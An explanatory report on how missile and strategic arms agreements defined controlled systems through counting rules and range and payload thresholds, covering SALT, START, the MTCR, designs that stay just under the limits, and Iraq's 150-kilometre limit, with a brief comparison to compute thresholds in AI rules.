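# Parametric thresholds and counting rules in missile and strategic arms agreements, and what they suggest for defining controlled AI systems

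## What the agreements limited and what they could observe

Strategic arms agreements limit the long-range nuclear weapons that states, chiefly the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), hold against each other. Since the first agreement in 1972, negotiators have had difficulty limiting what they cannot observe. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but they cannot see how many warheads each missile carries or how far it can fly, though these facts matter most to the country it threatens. Negotiators therefore limited things that each side could see, or numbers that both sides agreed to assume.

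### Missiles, launchers and warheads

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns its fuel early in the flight and then coasts along a high arc, and its payload falls to the target. A cruise missile is more like a small pilotless aircraft, kept up by an engine and aerodynamic lift for most of the way. The strategic treaties deal mainly with two kinds of long-range ballistic missile, the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which is launched from land, and the submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM). SALT II, the second of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreements, set the minimum range for an ICBM at 5,500 kilometres. The negotiators took that figure from the smallest gap between the two countries' mainlands, measured from the American northeast to the Soviet northwest, according to the text in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation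 of Strategic Offensive Arms*.

A launcher is the underground silo, submarine tube or heavy vehicle that holds and fires a missile. The number of launchers can differ from the number of missiles, because a silo can stand empty and a factory can build more missiles than there are silos to hold them.

A warhead travels inside a reentry vehicle, which protects it as it comes back into the atmosphere. Each reentry vehicle holds only one warhead, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) explains, so counting reentry vehicles also gives the number of warheads. The simplest missiles carry one reentry vehicle. A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several on a platform called a bus, which manoeuvres after the rocket burns out and releases each vehicle towards its own target.

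Two weights also matter. Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile at launch. Throw-weight is the weight of its useful load, meaning the reentry vehicles, the devices that dispense and aim them, and the decoys and other aids that help them get past defences. Throw-weight is a rough guide to what a missile could carry in future, because a missile with one warhead and a large throw-weight has room for more. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal 1982), a study for the US Congress, put the combined throw-weight of American ICBMs at about 2.2 million pounds and that of Soviet ICBMs at nearly 10 million.

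SALT II defined heavy bombers, the aircraft counterpart of these missiles, without setting a range or weight threshold. It named the existing types (the American B-52 and B-1, the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev) and included future types that could perform the same mission in a "similar or superior" manner. It also included bombers that carry long-range cruise missiles or air-launched ballistic missiles.

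### What one side could see of the other

The early agreements relied on national technical means, the treaty phrase for a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites and radars. Under SALT I, each side used satellite images rather than inspectors to monitor the other's silos, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) notes. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to impede them through deliberate concealment. The negotiating record in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021) includes a separate American statement stressing that the ban on concealment mattered for the places where submarines fit out and berth.

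How well such tools work depends largely on the object being observed. Silos are large and do not move, and submarines spend time in port, where a satellite can photograph them and their launch tubes. Missiles on vehicles are much harder to track, so the United States wanted to ban land-mobile ICBMs in 1972. The Soviet Union refused, and the agreement left them out. Production is even harder to monitor. Lowenthal noted that an outsider may detect raw materials arriving at a plant, or a change of work shifts, without learning what the plant makes until the product leaves.

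Each side can count the other's warheads mainly during flight tests, when its radars and other sensors can track the reentry vehicles a missile releases. These tests show how many a missile of that type has released, but the sensors can't count the warheads on a missile in its silo. Lowenthal concluded that there is "no sure way, other than physical inspection", to find the number on a missile in its launcher, and added that a single inspection would settle little unless inspectors kept returning.

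Throw-weight takes more work to determine. An observer has to follow the test from launch to reentry, intercept the telemetry (the performance data that the missile transmits to its own engineers), and calculate the weight from it. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown testified in 1979 that a new weapon needs 20 to 30 tests before its owner can rely on it, so the observer usually gets many chances. But a missile already in service flies less often, and its owner can encrypt the telemetry. SALT II prohibited encryption only where it impeded verification, which left the two governments to argue over when it did.

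A flight test likewise shows only how far a missile flew with the load it carried. The same missile might fly farther with a lighter load, so the test establishes a minimum for its range but not a maximum.

Specialists distinguish monitoring, which is collecting data, from verification, which is judging what the data mean and whether they call for a response. Much of the drafting in the later treaties aimed at verification, giving analysts rules for turning ambiguous data into agreed numbers.

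### The agreements

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) traces the bilateral agreements from 1972 onwards. The Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* and the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) describe the central limits of the two Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START I and New START). The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an arrangement among exporting countries, developed alongside the treaties.

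| Agreement | Date | What it limited | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | ICBM and SLBM launchers, and modern missile submarines | Ran for its five-year term, to 1977 |
| SALT II | 1979 | Missile launchers and heavy bombers (2,400 in all, falling to 2,250), with lower limits for MIRVed missiles | Never entered into force; the United States ended its voluntary restraint in 1986 |
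| MTCR | 1987 | Exports of missiles, drones and related technology, most strictly for systems able to carry 500 kg to 300 km | Still operating; 35 members in 2023 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | Eliminated ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles of intermediate range | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I | 1991 | 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers; 6,000 "accountable" warheads; 3,600 metric tons of missile throw-weight | Expired in December 2009 |
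| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | Deployed strategic warheads, to between 1,700 and 2,200 | New START superseded it in 2011 |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

These agreements differed in legal force. The INF Treaty, START I, the Moscow Treaty and New START were ratified treaties, while SALT I was an executive agreement that bound both governments for its term. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on SALT II, and the treaty was never ratified. The official history printed with the text in the Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021) explains that each signatory still had a duty under international law not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose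 until it made clear that it would not join. Beyond that duty, the two governments had made only political promises of restraint, and by 1986 President Reagan had concluded that the Soviet Union was not keeping its promises.

Unlike the treaties, the MTCR is an informal standard that seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) set up for their own export controls. It governs what members sell abroad and does not cap the missiles they may hold. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2020), the regime has no legally binding provisions and no regime-wide compliance procedure. A government that thinks another member has broken the guidelines can talk to that member or raise the matter at the annual meeting. The MTCR's numerical threshold is still worth comparing with the treaties' thresholds, since states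 have argued over it and designed around it in much the same ways, but its record is weaker evidence about how well a binding rule with inspectors would work.

### Why the counted unit matters

SALT I counted launchers. It barred both sides from starting new fixed ICBM silos, which left the United States with 1,054 and the Soviet Union with 1,618, including those under construction. The number of submarine launchers could rise to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, but above a base level each new one had to replace an older launcher. The agreement limited launchers, instead of missiles or warheads, partly because of what satellites could do. Lowenthal described this choice as "in part an expression of monitoring capabilities and their limits".

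The freeze required the Soviet Union to stop adding ICBMs at the rate it had during the negotiations. Its force had grown from around 1,000 to around 1,500 in that period, with some 200 more appearing each year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1*.

Article IV of the Interim Agreement allowed each side to modernise and replace its missiles. The two delegations agreed only that silo dimensions would not grow "significantly", which they understood as no more than 10 to 15 percent. A state could therefore replace a single-warhead missile with one carrying several warheads without changing its launcher count. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes that the agreement "did not address warhead numbers". The agreement also did not cover bombers.

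By Lowenthal's 1982 figures, the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles, each reportedly with three warheads, and 320 Poseidon submarine missiles with nine or ten apiece. Those 870 launchers carried between about 4,500 and 4,900 warheads. Engineers had also tested the Minuteman III with as many as seven reentry vehicles, and satellite images of the 550 silos would have looked the same whether they held 1,650 warheads or 3,850.

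Much of the American argument about SALT I was nonetheless about launchers, and critics complained that the Soviet Union had more of them. A history from the U.S. Department of Defense attributes the unequal totals to an American technological lead, including a lead in warheads, which the agreement did not limit. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* made the more damaging point that multiple warheads had undone the reason for balancing launchers. If each side has 1,000 silos and one warhead on each missile, an attacker who aims one warhead at every enemy silo uses up the entire force, and some silos survive because some warheads miss. With ten warheads on each missile, the attacker can aim two warheads at each of the 1,000 silos using only 200 missiles, and still has 800 left. Equal numbers of launchers, which discourage a first strike when each missile has one warhead, therefore do little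 to discourage one when each has ten.

SALT I left the most important form of growth unregulated because it counted launchers, which had been a fair stand-in for warheads when most missiles carried only one. It would be too strong to say that the agreement caused the spread of MIRVs, since the American programme was already well under way when the two governments signed.

### Quantities of concern and their proxies

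The launcher count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one the parties care about. In the strategic treaties, that was roughly how many warheads could arrive and where. A proxy is useful if the other side can check it and if it moves together with the quantity of concern. SALT I's launcher count was easy to check, but it stopped tracking deliverable warheads once MIRVs arrived. Throw-weight tracks what a missile could deliver much better than a launcher count does, but it is much harder to measure from outside.

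Later negotiators still relied on proxies but tried to improve them, using four main devices. The simplest is the parametric threshold, a numerical line on a technical characteristic that decides whether an item is controlled, such as the MTCR's 500-kilogram payload and 300-kilometre range. A threshold doesn't set how much each controlled item counts for. For that, START I used attribution, which counted every missile of a given type as carrying an agreed number of warheads, so nobody had to look inside the nose cone to count them. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the agreed number was usually the maximum from that type's tests.

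Both devices depend on the idea of a type, a class of missile, launcher or aircraft that an agreement treats as one design. A state can blur the line between types by changing a design a little at a time. SALT II allowed each side only one new type of ICBM, so it had to define how different a missile must be to count as new. The definition included a margin of five percent on length, diameter, launch-weight and throw-weight.

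Aircraft raised the opposite difficulty, because aircraft that look alike can do different jobs. The Soviet Union had 31 tankers of the same Myasishchev type as one of its heavy bombers. In SALT II it agreed to give the tankers functionally related observable differences, which are visible features that show whether an aircraft can perform a controlled mission.

Rules on artificial intelligence face a related difficulty. They are concerned with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, which an outsider cannot determine by inspecting a data centre or reading a product description. Developers learn about these capabilities by testing, and a model may be able to do more than it did in a test. Rule-writers have therefore used substitutes, above all training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point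 operations). Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer then stores, copies and runs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a hypothetical agreement under which certain high-risk training runs would need an independent auditor's approval, and suggests a high compute threshold as one possible way to identify those runs. It adds that the threshold should ideally change over time, because better algorithms may let a developer reach the same dangerous capability with less compute.

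## How the Missile Technology Control Regime draws its line at 300 km and 500 kg

The MTCR's threshold, a payload of 500 kilograms and a range of 300 kilometres, is the simplest parametric threshold in missile control. The founders set it in the regime's annex, which lists the goods whose export members agree to control. They were mainly concerned with whether a buyer could use a missile to deliver a nuclear weapon. That depends partly on a warhead that may not exist yet, so they based the threshold on the missile's payload and range instead.

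### Where the numbers came from

In the late 1970s American officials grew concerned that developing countries were building rockets out of imported parts, many of them sold for civilian use. In *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, Bowen (1997) lists Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India as the main cases, and notes that each also had a civilian nuclear programme and a suspected military one. In November 1982 President Reagan directed his government to restrain the spread of nuclear-capable missiles. The United States negotiated with the other founding governments from 1983 until they announced the regime in April 1987, and during those talks they had to agree on which missiles were nuclear-capable.

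Members keep their meeting records confidential, so the best evidence for why they chose these numbers comes from people and governments that took part. Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, explained in *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense* (2007) that 500 kilograms is "the mass of a relatively unsophisticated nuclear weapon" and that 300 kilometres is the strategic distance in the most compact theatres where the negotiators thought nuclear weapons likely to be used. Bowen adds that the negotiators were thinking mainly of the Middle East.

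*A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) summarises a Canadian government release that gives much the same reason for the weight: new nuclear states would probably start with heavy, crude weapons. The release relates 300 kilometres to the distances in most of the likely theatres, but also calls the figure a convenient, workable and achievable basis for export controls. The figure therefore seems to have been partly a military estimate and partly something that seven governments could agree on. Neither account explains why the limit is 300 kilometres rather than 250 or 350.

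The 500 kg figure was a cautious estimate. Bowen describes it as the perceived minimum weight for an unsophisticated warhead, and some early weapons were much heavier, such as France's AN 11, which was first tested in 1962 and weighed about 1,500 kg. A country could build a considerably lighter warhead than that and still need a missile above the 500 kg threshold. The threshold is less useful against a state that can build light warheads.

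Practicality also led the founders to exclude manned aircraft, even though a bomber can carry a nuclear weapon as well as a missile can. At the regime's launch in 1987, an American official argued that missiles offer more speed and surprise, and that governments could not feasibly impose similar controls on an aircraft trade worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

The two numbers have not changed since. The British government told Parliament in June 1990 that it had no plans to lower them (Hansard, 1990), and the 2024 edition of the annex still uses them. The Trump administration has changed how the United States interprets the regime. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* welcomes the change but argues that it is too small.

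### The two categories

The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) has 20 numbered items, three of them reserved for future use. Items 1 and 2 make up Category I, and the rest make up Category II.

Item 1 covers complete systems above the line, whatever their purpose, along with the production facilities, software and technical knowledge that go with them. It includes satellite launchers, sounding rockets (which carry instruments into the upper atmosphere), target drones and reconnaissance drones. Cruise missiles and drones were in the text from the start, as Spector (2018) points out in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, though some later writers have assumed that the founders dealt only with ballistic missiles and that members added the rest afterwards. In a foreword to Speier's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995),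 a history of the negotiations, the former American official Vann Van Diepen remarks that people still routinely misunderstand the regime's texts.

Including space launchers was contentious. By Bowen's account, the United States needed some 18 months to persuade all its partners that controls on ballistic missiles would not work without controls on launchers, which use almost the same technology. The threshold also covers some defensive weapons. Speier noted that Israel's Arrow interceptor exceeds it and the American interceptors in Alaska and California exceed it by a wide margin.

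Item 2 covers major subsystems, such as rocket stages, engines, reentry vehicles and guidance sets. Without it, a buyer could import the parts of a controlled missile and assemble them. Some subsystems have their own thresholds. A rocket motor, for instance, falls under Item 2 if its total impulse (thrust added up over the whole burn) is at least 1.1 million newton-seconds. A complete system that contains a Category I item is also Category I, unless nobody could separate, remove or copy that item.

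The regime's guidelines, which the American government reprints in its *MTCR Annex Handbook* (2017), set a "strong presumption to deny" Category I exports, whatever their purpose. A government may approve one only on rare occasions. It must then obtain binding undertakings from the recipient government and take responsibility itself for ensuring that the item is put only to its stated use. Members do not authorise exports of Category I production facilities at all. Each government makes its own licensing decisions.

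Category II leaves governments more discretion. It mostly covers components, materials and test equipment that also have uses outside missiles, but Item 19 covers complete rockets and drones that do not meet the criteria of Item 1.

| What the exporter wants to sell | Place in the annex | Default treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket or drone able to deliver 500 kg or more to 300 km or more | Item 1, Category I | Strong presumption of denial |
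| Rocket or drone able to fly 300 km or more, but not with 500 kg | Item 19, Category II | Case-by-case review |
| Shorter-range drone with certain navigation and spraying equipment | Item 19, Category II | Case-by-case review |
| Any missile that the exporter's government judges to be intended for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Listed or unlisted | Strong presumption of denial |

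### What counts as range and payload

A manufacturer can honestly quote a short range by assuming a heavy load, an inefficient flight path or a partly filled tank. The annex's definitions remove most of this freedom.

Range is the maximum distance that a system "is capable of travelling in the mode of stable flight", measured along the ground beneath its path. Officials assume a full load of fuel or propellant and a standard atmosphere with no wind, and they disregard operational restrictions and limits imposed by telemetry or a data link. They calculate a rocket's range using the trajectory that takes it farthest, and a drone's or cruise missile's range using a one-way flight at the most fuel-efficient speed and altitude. A drone whose radio link keeps it within 150 kilometres of its control station could still have a range of thousands of kilometres under the annex.

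Payload is the total mass that a system can carry or deliver and that is "not used to maintain flight". Fuel and engines are therefore excluded, while the warhead and much of the equipment around it are included. On a ballistic missile with separating reentry vehicles, the payload comprises:

- the reentry vehicles with their own guidance and countermeasures, and the munitions
- the arming and firing mechanisms
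- decoys and other countermeasures that separate from the bus
- removable supports and release mechanisms
- the bus itself, apart from any systems that the other stages need

Payload, as the regime defines it, is closer to throw-weight than to the weight of a nuclear explosive alone. For a missile whose reentry vehicle stays attached, payload includes the munitions, the arming mechanisms, and the supports and countermeasures that someone could remove without damaging the structure. For a reconnaissance drone, it includes the cameras and their removable mountings, which a buyer might replace with a weapon.

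Item 1 applies to systems "capable of" delivering the load. Under the annex, equipment is capable of a purpose if it is suitable for it, even if nobody configured or specified it for that purpose. Elsewhere the annex uses the much narrower phrase "specially designed", which excludes equipment with any other function.

Together these definitions measure the most the hardware could do under standard conditions. The MTCR handbook, which is an American guide and not an official text of the regime, warns that this inherent capability can differ significantly from the manufacturer's specifications or the intended use. Its example is a rocket that the manufacturer specifies for launching satellites lighter than 500 kilograms. The same rocket might carry more than 500 kilograms farther than 300 kilometres, because reaching orbit takes far more energy than a short ballistic flight.

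### Trading payload for range

A missile with a lighter load reaches a higher speed on the same propellant and flies farther. Each design therefore has a curve of possible ranges and payloads, and a sales brochure may show only one point on it. The introduction to the annex instructs governments to take account of the ability to trade off range and payload when they review an export. In practice, an official needs to work out how much the missile could carry over 300 kilometres. If the figure is 500 kilograms or more, the missile belongs in Category I.

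The following example is illustrative, and all of its figures are invented. A manufacturer advertises a single-stage missile that carries 700 kilograms to 280 kilometres. Its empty body weighs 1,300 kilograms, it holds 3,300 kilograms of propellant, and its exhaust leaves the engine at 2,300 metres per second. The rocket equation gives its speed when the propellant runs out:

burnout speed = exhaust speed × ln(launch mass ÷ burnout mass) − losses

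Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and losses to gravity and air resistance are taken as 585 metres per second throughout. For a short flight at the best launch angle, the range is roughly the burnout speed squared divided by the acceleration of gravity (9.81 metres per second squared).

| Payload | Launch mass | Burnout mass | Burnout speed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 kg (as advertised) | 5,300 kg | 2,000 kg | 1,656 m/s | 280 km |
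| 620 kg | 5,220 kg | 1,920 kg | 1,715 m/s | 300 km |
| 500 kg | 5,100 kg | 1,800 kg | 1,810 m/s | 334 km |

With its advertised payload of 700 kilograms, the missile has a range of 280 kilometres, 20 short of the Category I threshold. The manufacturer's claim is accurate, but without any change to its engine, the missile can carry 620 kilograms for 300 kilometres, which is 120 kilograms more than the Category I minimum. With 500 kilograms, it flies about 334 kilometres.

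Real cases are harder because an outside analyst has to estimate the masses and the engine's performance. A paper from the Nautilus Institute on an American ship-based interceptor calculated a range of 261 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload, which would put it below the line. The paper argued that the interceptor might still belong in Category I, because the model was uncertain and a simple upgrade to the propulsion was possible. But it also noted that carrying such a weapon would shift the missile's centre of gravity and could make it aerodynamically unstable, so the missile may not fly well with a calculated combination of range and payload.

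The annex only partly settles whether governments should assess a missile as built or as it could be modified. Its definition of range refers to the system's design characteristics, which suggests the missile as built. The handbook also lists carrying more or less propellant, or "other modifications", as ways to trade range against payload. Almost any missile near the line would cross it after enough modification, so governments have to judge how much to assume. They have sometimes disagreed even about a lighter warhead, as when Washington and Beijing disputed whether China's M-11 missile exceeded the limits.

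### Why drones and cruise missiles are harder to assess

*Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a chapter of an older handbook to the annex, says that a drone's inherent capability may be more complex to determine than a ballistic missile's. This is largely because a ballistic missile's range depends mostly on its speed and angle at burnout, while a drone or cruise missile burns fuel throughout its flight, so its range changes with speed and altitude. A jet-powered cruise missile that flies low to avoid radar usually burns more fuel per kilometre than it would higher up. Its maker might quote the low-altitude range, which is the one that matters to a military customer, but the annex requires the range to be calculated for the more fuel-efficient flight.

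Carrying more fuel also leaves less of the take-off weight for payload. The MTCR handbook gives an endurance of 24 to 48 hours for several of the large drones under Item 1, and typical speeds of 360 to 640 kilometres an hour for drones other than cruise missiles. Even at the lowest speed, a drone covers 300 kilometres in 50 minutes. The range threshold therefore makes almost no difference to how an aircraft that can stay up all day is classified, and its classification depends on payload.

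Suppose, again with invented figures, that a drone carries 350 kilograms of sensors and enough fuel for 24 hours. Its advertised payload is well below 500 kilograms. But a one-way flight of 50 minutes would need only a small part of that fuel, and the owner might be able to carry another 150 kilograms of payload in place of the rest, bringing the total to 500. Whether this would work depends on the strength of the wings and mountings, the space inside the body and the balance of the aircraft. The exporter knows these details, but a licensing official may have to request or estimate them.

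### Chemical and biological weapons, and the rule about intent

The original guidelines dealt only with nuclear weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspections revealed that Iraq had designed warheads to carry chemical and biological agents on a variety of missiles, and the members decided to extend the regime to cover these weapons. The 500-kilogram line was little help because it was based on a property of nuclear weapons that chemical and biological weapons don't share.

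A nuclear weapon needs a critical mass, the amount of fissile material that can sustain a chain reaction, and the components around that material add weight. Chemical and biological weapons have no such physical minimum, though a smaller load of nerve agent may harm fewer people. The members could have lowered the payload figure, but any new number would have been arbitrary. It would also have interfered with trade because, as Ozga points out, members regularly exported smaller missile systems to countries outside the regime.

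The regime's members kept the line at 300 km and 500 kg and added other rules around it. Spector describes three changes in 1992 and 1993. The members rewrote the regime's purpose to include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They added Item 19, which requires an export licence for any complete missile able to fly 300 km, however little it can carry. They also extended the strong presumption of denial to any missile, listed or not, that the exporting government judges to be intended for delivering such weapons.

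Item 19 drops the payload test but keeps the range test, which fits chemical and biological weapons only slightly better than the payload test does, because a short-range drone can spray an agent over a town. The annex now addresses this danger with a separate rule based on equipment instead of range. It covers a drone that can navigate by itself, or that an operator can control beyond direct sight, if it has an aerosol dispenser holding more than 20 litres or is designed or modified to take one. Crop-dusting drones can meet that description, and the annex exempts only model aircraft specially designed for recreation or competition.

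Unlike a parametric threshold, the rule about intent requires a government to weigh "all available, persuasive information", including the recipient's missile and space programmes, the assurances it offers, and the risk that the goods will reach terrorists. Bowen writes that the rule shifted the regime's focus to recipients' intentions, regardless of range and payload. That overstates the change, because a Category I missile is still subject to the presumption of denial even if the buyer's intentions are harmless. The rule matters for missiles below the line, which governments would otherwise review case by case.

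The intent rule's main advantage over the numerical thresholds is that a buyer cannot escape it by shortening a missile's range or reducing its payload. Its weakness is that the exporting government, which may want the sale, judges the buyer's intent. Governments that share the same intelligence can still disagree about what a buyer plans to do, whereas engineers who agree on a missile's mass and engine performance should calculate similar ranges.

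Members later applied the same approach to goods that are not on the list. Under a "catch-all" provision that Spector dates to 2003, an exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item if its government has warned that the item may be intended for use with delivery systems for these weapons. An exporter who knows of such a purpose must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The United States had adopted a similar rule in December 1990, after its exports to Iraq had shown, in Bowen's account, that no annex could include every item that might be used in missiles.

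## Missiles designed under the line, and drones caught above it

A numerical threshold can exclude systems nearly as dangerous as those it controls, and it can include systems that never worried its drafters. The MTCR's threshold of 300 kilometres in range and 500 kilograms in payload has done both. Iraq pushed against a similar threshold in the 1990s under much stricter conditions, with the United Nations limiting its missiles to a range of 150 kilometres and sending inspectors to enforce it.

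### Just short of 300 kilometres

Russia builds a short-range ballistic missile, the Iskander, for its own army and offers foreign buyers a version called the Iskander-E. *ISKANDER-E Tactical Ballistic Missile System*, a product page from the state arms exporter Rosoboronexport, gives the export version a maximum range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms. That puts it 20 kilometres and 20 kilograms below the Category I thresholds. *9K720 Iskander (SS-26)*, a profile by the Washington research institute CSIS, gives the Russian army's version a range of 400 to 500 kilometres and a payload of up to 700 kilograms.

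The trade publication Army Technology describes the Iskander-E as designed to meet the MTCR guidelines. This is a journalist's description, not a statement from the designers, so the case for deliberate design rests mostly on inference from the figures. The inference is fairly strong, because the export missile has at least 30 percent less range than the domestic one and it is hard to think of a military reason for stopping at 280 kilometres.

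The figures don't show how the engineers shortened the range, which affects how easily a buyer could restore it. A smaller motor would be hard to undo, but a software limit or a casing only partly filled with propellant might be easier to reverse. Under the annex, officials are to disregard restrictions of that kind when they calculate range.

If the published numbers are true maximums, the missile also passes the trade-off test. It flies 280 kilometres with 480 kilograms, so it can't carry 500 kilograms to 300 kilometres. With a lighter warhead it might well exceed 300 kilometres, but it would then fall only under Item 19 and case-by-case review. The published range may not be a true maximum, however, because Rosoboronexport advertises a missile that manoeuvres while its motor burns and again near the target. Manoeuvring shortens a missile's range, and the annex counts the trajectory that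 maximises range. If the 280 kilometres allows for manoeuvres, the range under the annex is longer.

Britain and France disagreed with the United States about the Black Shaheen, a version of their Storm Shadow cruise missile that they sold to the United Arab Emirates. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the two sellers calculated its range at sea level and got less than 300 kilometres. American officials calculated it at altitude, got more than 400, and considered the sale a violation. Both calculations could have been correct, because a cruise missile's range depends heavily on altitude. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime had agreed on a range limit but not on how to measure range for cruise missiles. They standardised the method in 2002, after the sale.

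### Iraq's 150-kilometre limit

After the 1991 Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 barred Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A monitoring plan that the Council approved later that year extended the ban to any delivery system capable of exceeding 150 kilometres, whatever its payload. Iraq therefore could not defend a missile by arguing that its heavy warhead kept it within the limit. Inspectors from the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), and later from the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), applied these rules.

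Iraq could still develop missiles below the 150-kilometre limit, so its engineers kept working on the technology that longer-range missiles need. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* reports that many of the designs they showed to UNSCOM had theoretical ranges of 149.7 or 149.8 kilometres, and treats this as a thinly disguised attempt to subvert the restrictions. By the rough range formula from the previous section, a range of 150 kilometres requires a burnout speed of about 1,213 metres per second, and a range of 149.7 kilometres requires about 1,212. Ordinary variation in weather and propellant between two flights could easily change the speed by more than that difference.

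UNMOVIC's *Twenty-first quarterly report* (2005) reviews what inspectors learned from enforcing the 150-kilometre limit. They could easily classify the Scud-B, which flies about 300 kilometres, and Iraq's Al Hussein, which flew about 600. Missiles with ranges near the limit required expert judgement. Missiles still in development were even harder to judge, because Iraq could change the fuel load, the payload or the engine's burn time after the inspectors had watched a test. UNMOVIC concluded that range alone was an "insufficient criterion" for a missile under development.

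The inspectors therefore added limits on things they could check directly:

- Iraq was to keep the body of every liquid-propellant missile within a diameter of 600 millimetres.
- It was not to convert the SA-2, a Soviet-made anti-aircraft missile, for use against ground targets, or to use SA-2 parts for that purpose.
- It was not to test SA-2 engines that had shut-off valves or that engineers had modified to burn for longer.
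- It was to mix solid propellant in vessels no larger than 210 litres.

UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* (2003) describes the last limit and its effect. The motor of one solid-propellant missile, the Al Fatah, needed five separate batches of propellant. Iraq had trouble making good motors this way, though UNMOVIC attributed much of the trouble to the uneven quality of the raw materials.

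### Why inspectors measured the diameter

An inspector can measure a missile's diameter in a workshop before anyone has flown it. The measurement says something about range because most of a liquid-fuelled missile is a cylinder full of propellant. For a given length, the volume of a cylinder grows with the square of its diameter:

propellant ratio = (new diameter ÷ old diameter)²

An early version of Iraq's Al Samoud missile was 500 millimetres in diameter. A missile of the same length could hold 1.44 times as much propellant at the inspectors' limit of 600 millimetres, and 2.31 times as much at the 760 millimetres of the later Al Samoud 2. An analysis from the Washington Institute makes the same calculation and cites missile analyst Robert Schmucker's estimate that the wider missile could fly nearly twice as far.

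Diameter is an imperfect proxy, since a designer can also add propellant by making the missile longer. Extra propellant helps little unless the engine burns for longer or the missile has more thrust, so the inspectors also restricted engine tests. UNMOVIC noted that a 760-millimetre body had room for two SA-2 engines side by side, and that two engines with longer propellant tanks could take the missile further beyond the permitted range. It found no evidence that Iraq was trying this.

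The diameter limit also helped inspectors judge what a missile might carry, in addition to how far it might fly. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, inspectors did not think Iraq could fit a nuclear warhead on a missile less than 600 millimetres wide. Before the war, Iraq had been working on a one-tonne warhead design that called for a diameter of 800 millimetres.

UNSCOM's chairman, not the Security Council, set the 600-millimetre figure in a 1994 letter to Iraq. UNMOVIC reports that Iraq never formally accepted the inspectors' technical restrictions but produced no missile that broke them until the inspectors withdrew in December 1998.

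### The Al Samoud 2

Iraq developed the Al Samoud 2 while the inspectors were away. They returned in November 2002, and in December Iraq gave the United Nations a declaration of about 12,000 pages, which included new information about its missiles. Hans Blix, who headed UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in *An Update on Inspection* (Blix, 2003) that the Al Samoud 2 had flown as far as 183 kilometres in tests and the Al Fatah as far as 161. He said that the missiles might be "prima facie cases of proscribed systems" but wanted a technical review before reaching a conclusion. Iraqi officials had told him that the finished missiles would stay under 150 kilometres.

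The Al Samoud 2 exceeded the 150-kilometre limit in 13 tests. *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits*, from February 2003, puts the total number of tests at 40, but other accounts put it at 23, so either about a third or more than half of the flights were over the limit. The longest flight exceeded it by 22 percent. By the rough formula, that takes a burnout speed only about 10 percent higher than a 150-kilometre flight needs, so a small improvement in engine performance could account for it.

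In February, missile experts from seven countries, including the United States, Russia, China and France, met UNMOVIC's specialists for two days. They agreed unanimously, based on data Iraq had supplied, that both declared variants of the Al Samoud 2 could exceed 150 kilometres (Blix, 2003, *Briefing of the Security Council*). They needed clearer data from Iraq before they could judge the Al Fatah, which had also flown past the limit. Iraq gave that missile's range as 144 kilometres, and the inspectors ran out of time to settle the question.

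UNMOVIC banned the Al Samoud 2 because it could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, whatever range Iraq intended for the finished missile. Its diameter also exceeded the 1994 limit, but that was not the formal ground for the ban. The wider body was a visible change that made little sense for a missile meant to stay within 150 kilometres, and it gave inspectors reason to ask for the data that decided the matter.

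Iraq accepted the ruling and began destroying the missiles under supervision on 1 March 2003. By 17 March it had destroyed 72 missiles and 47 warheads, according to a joint UNMOVIC and IAEA statement (IAEA 2003). Dawn's *Baghdad destroys more missiles* put the stock at around 120, so about 40 percent of the missiles were left when the approaching war ended the inspections.

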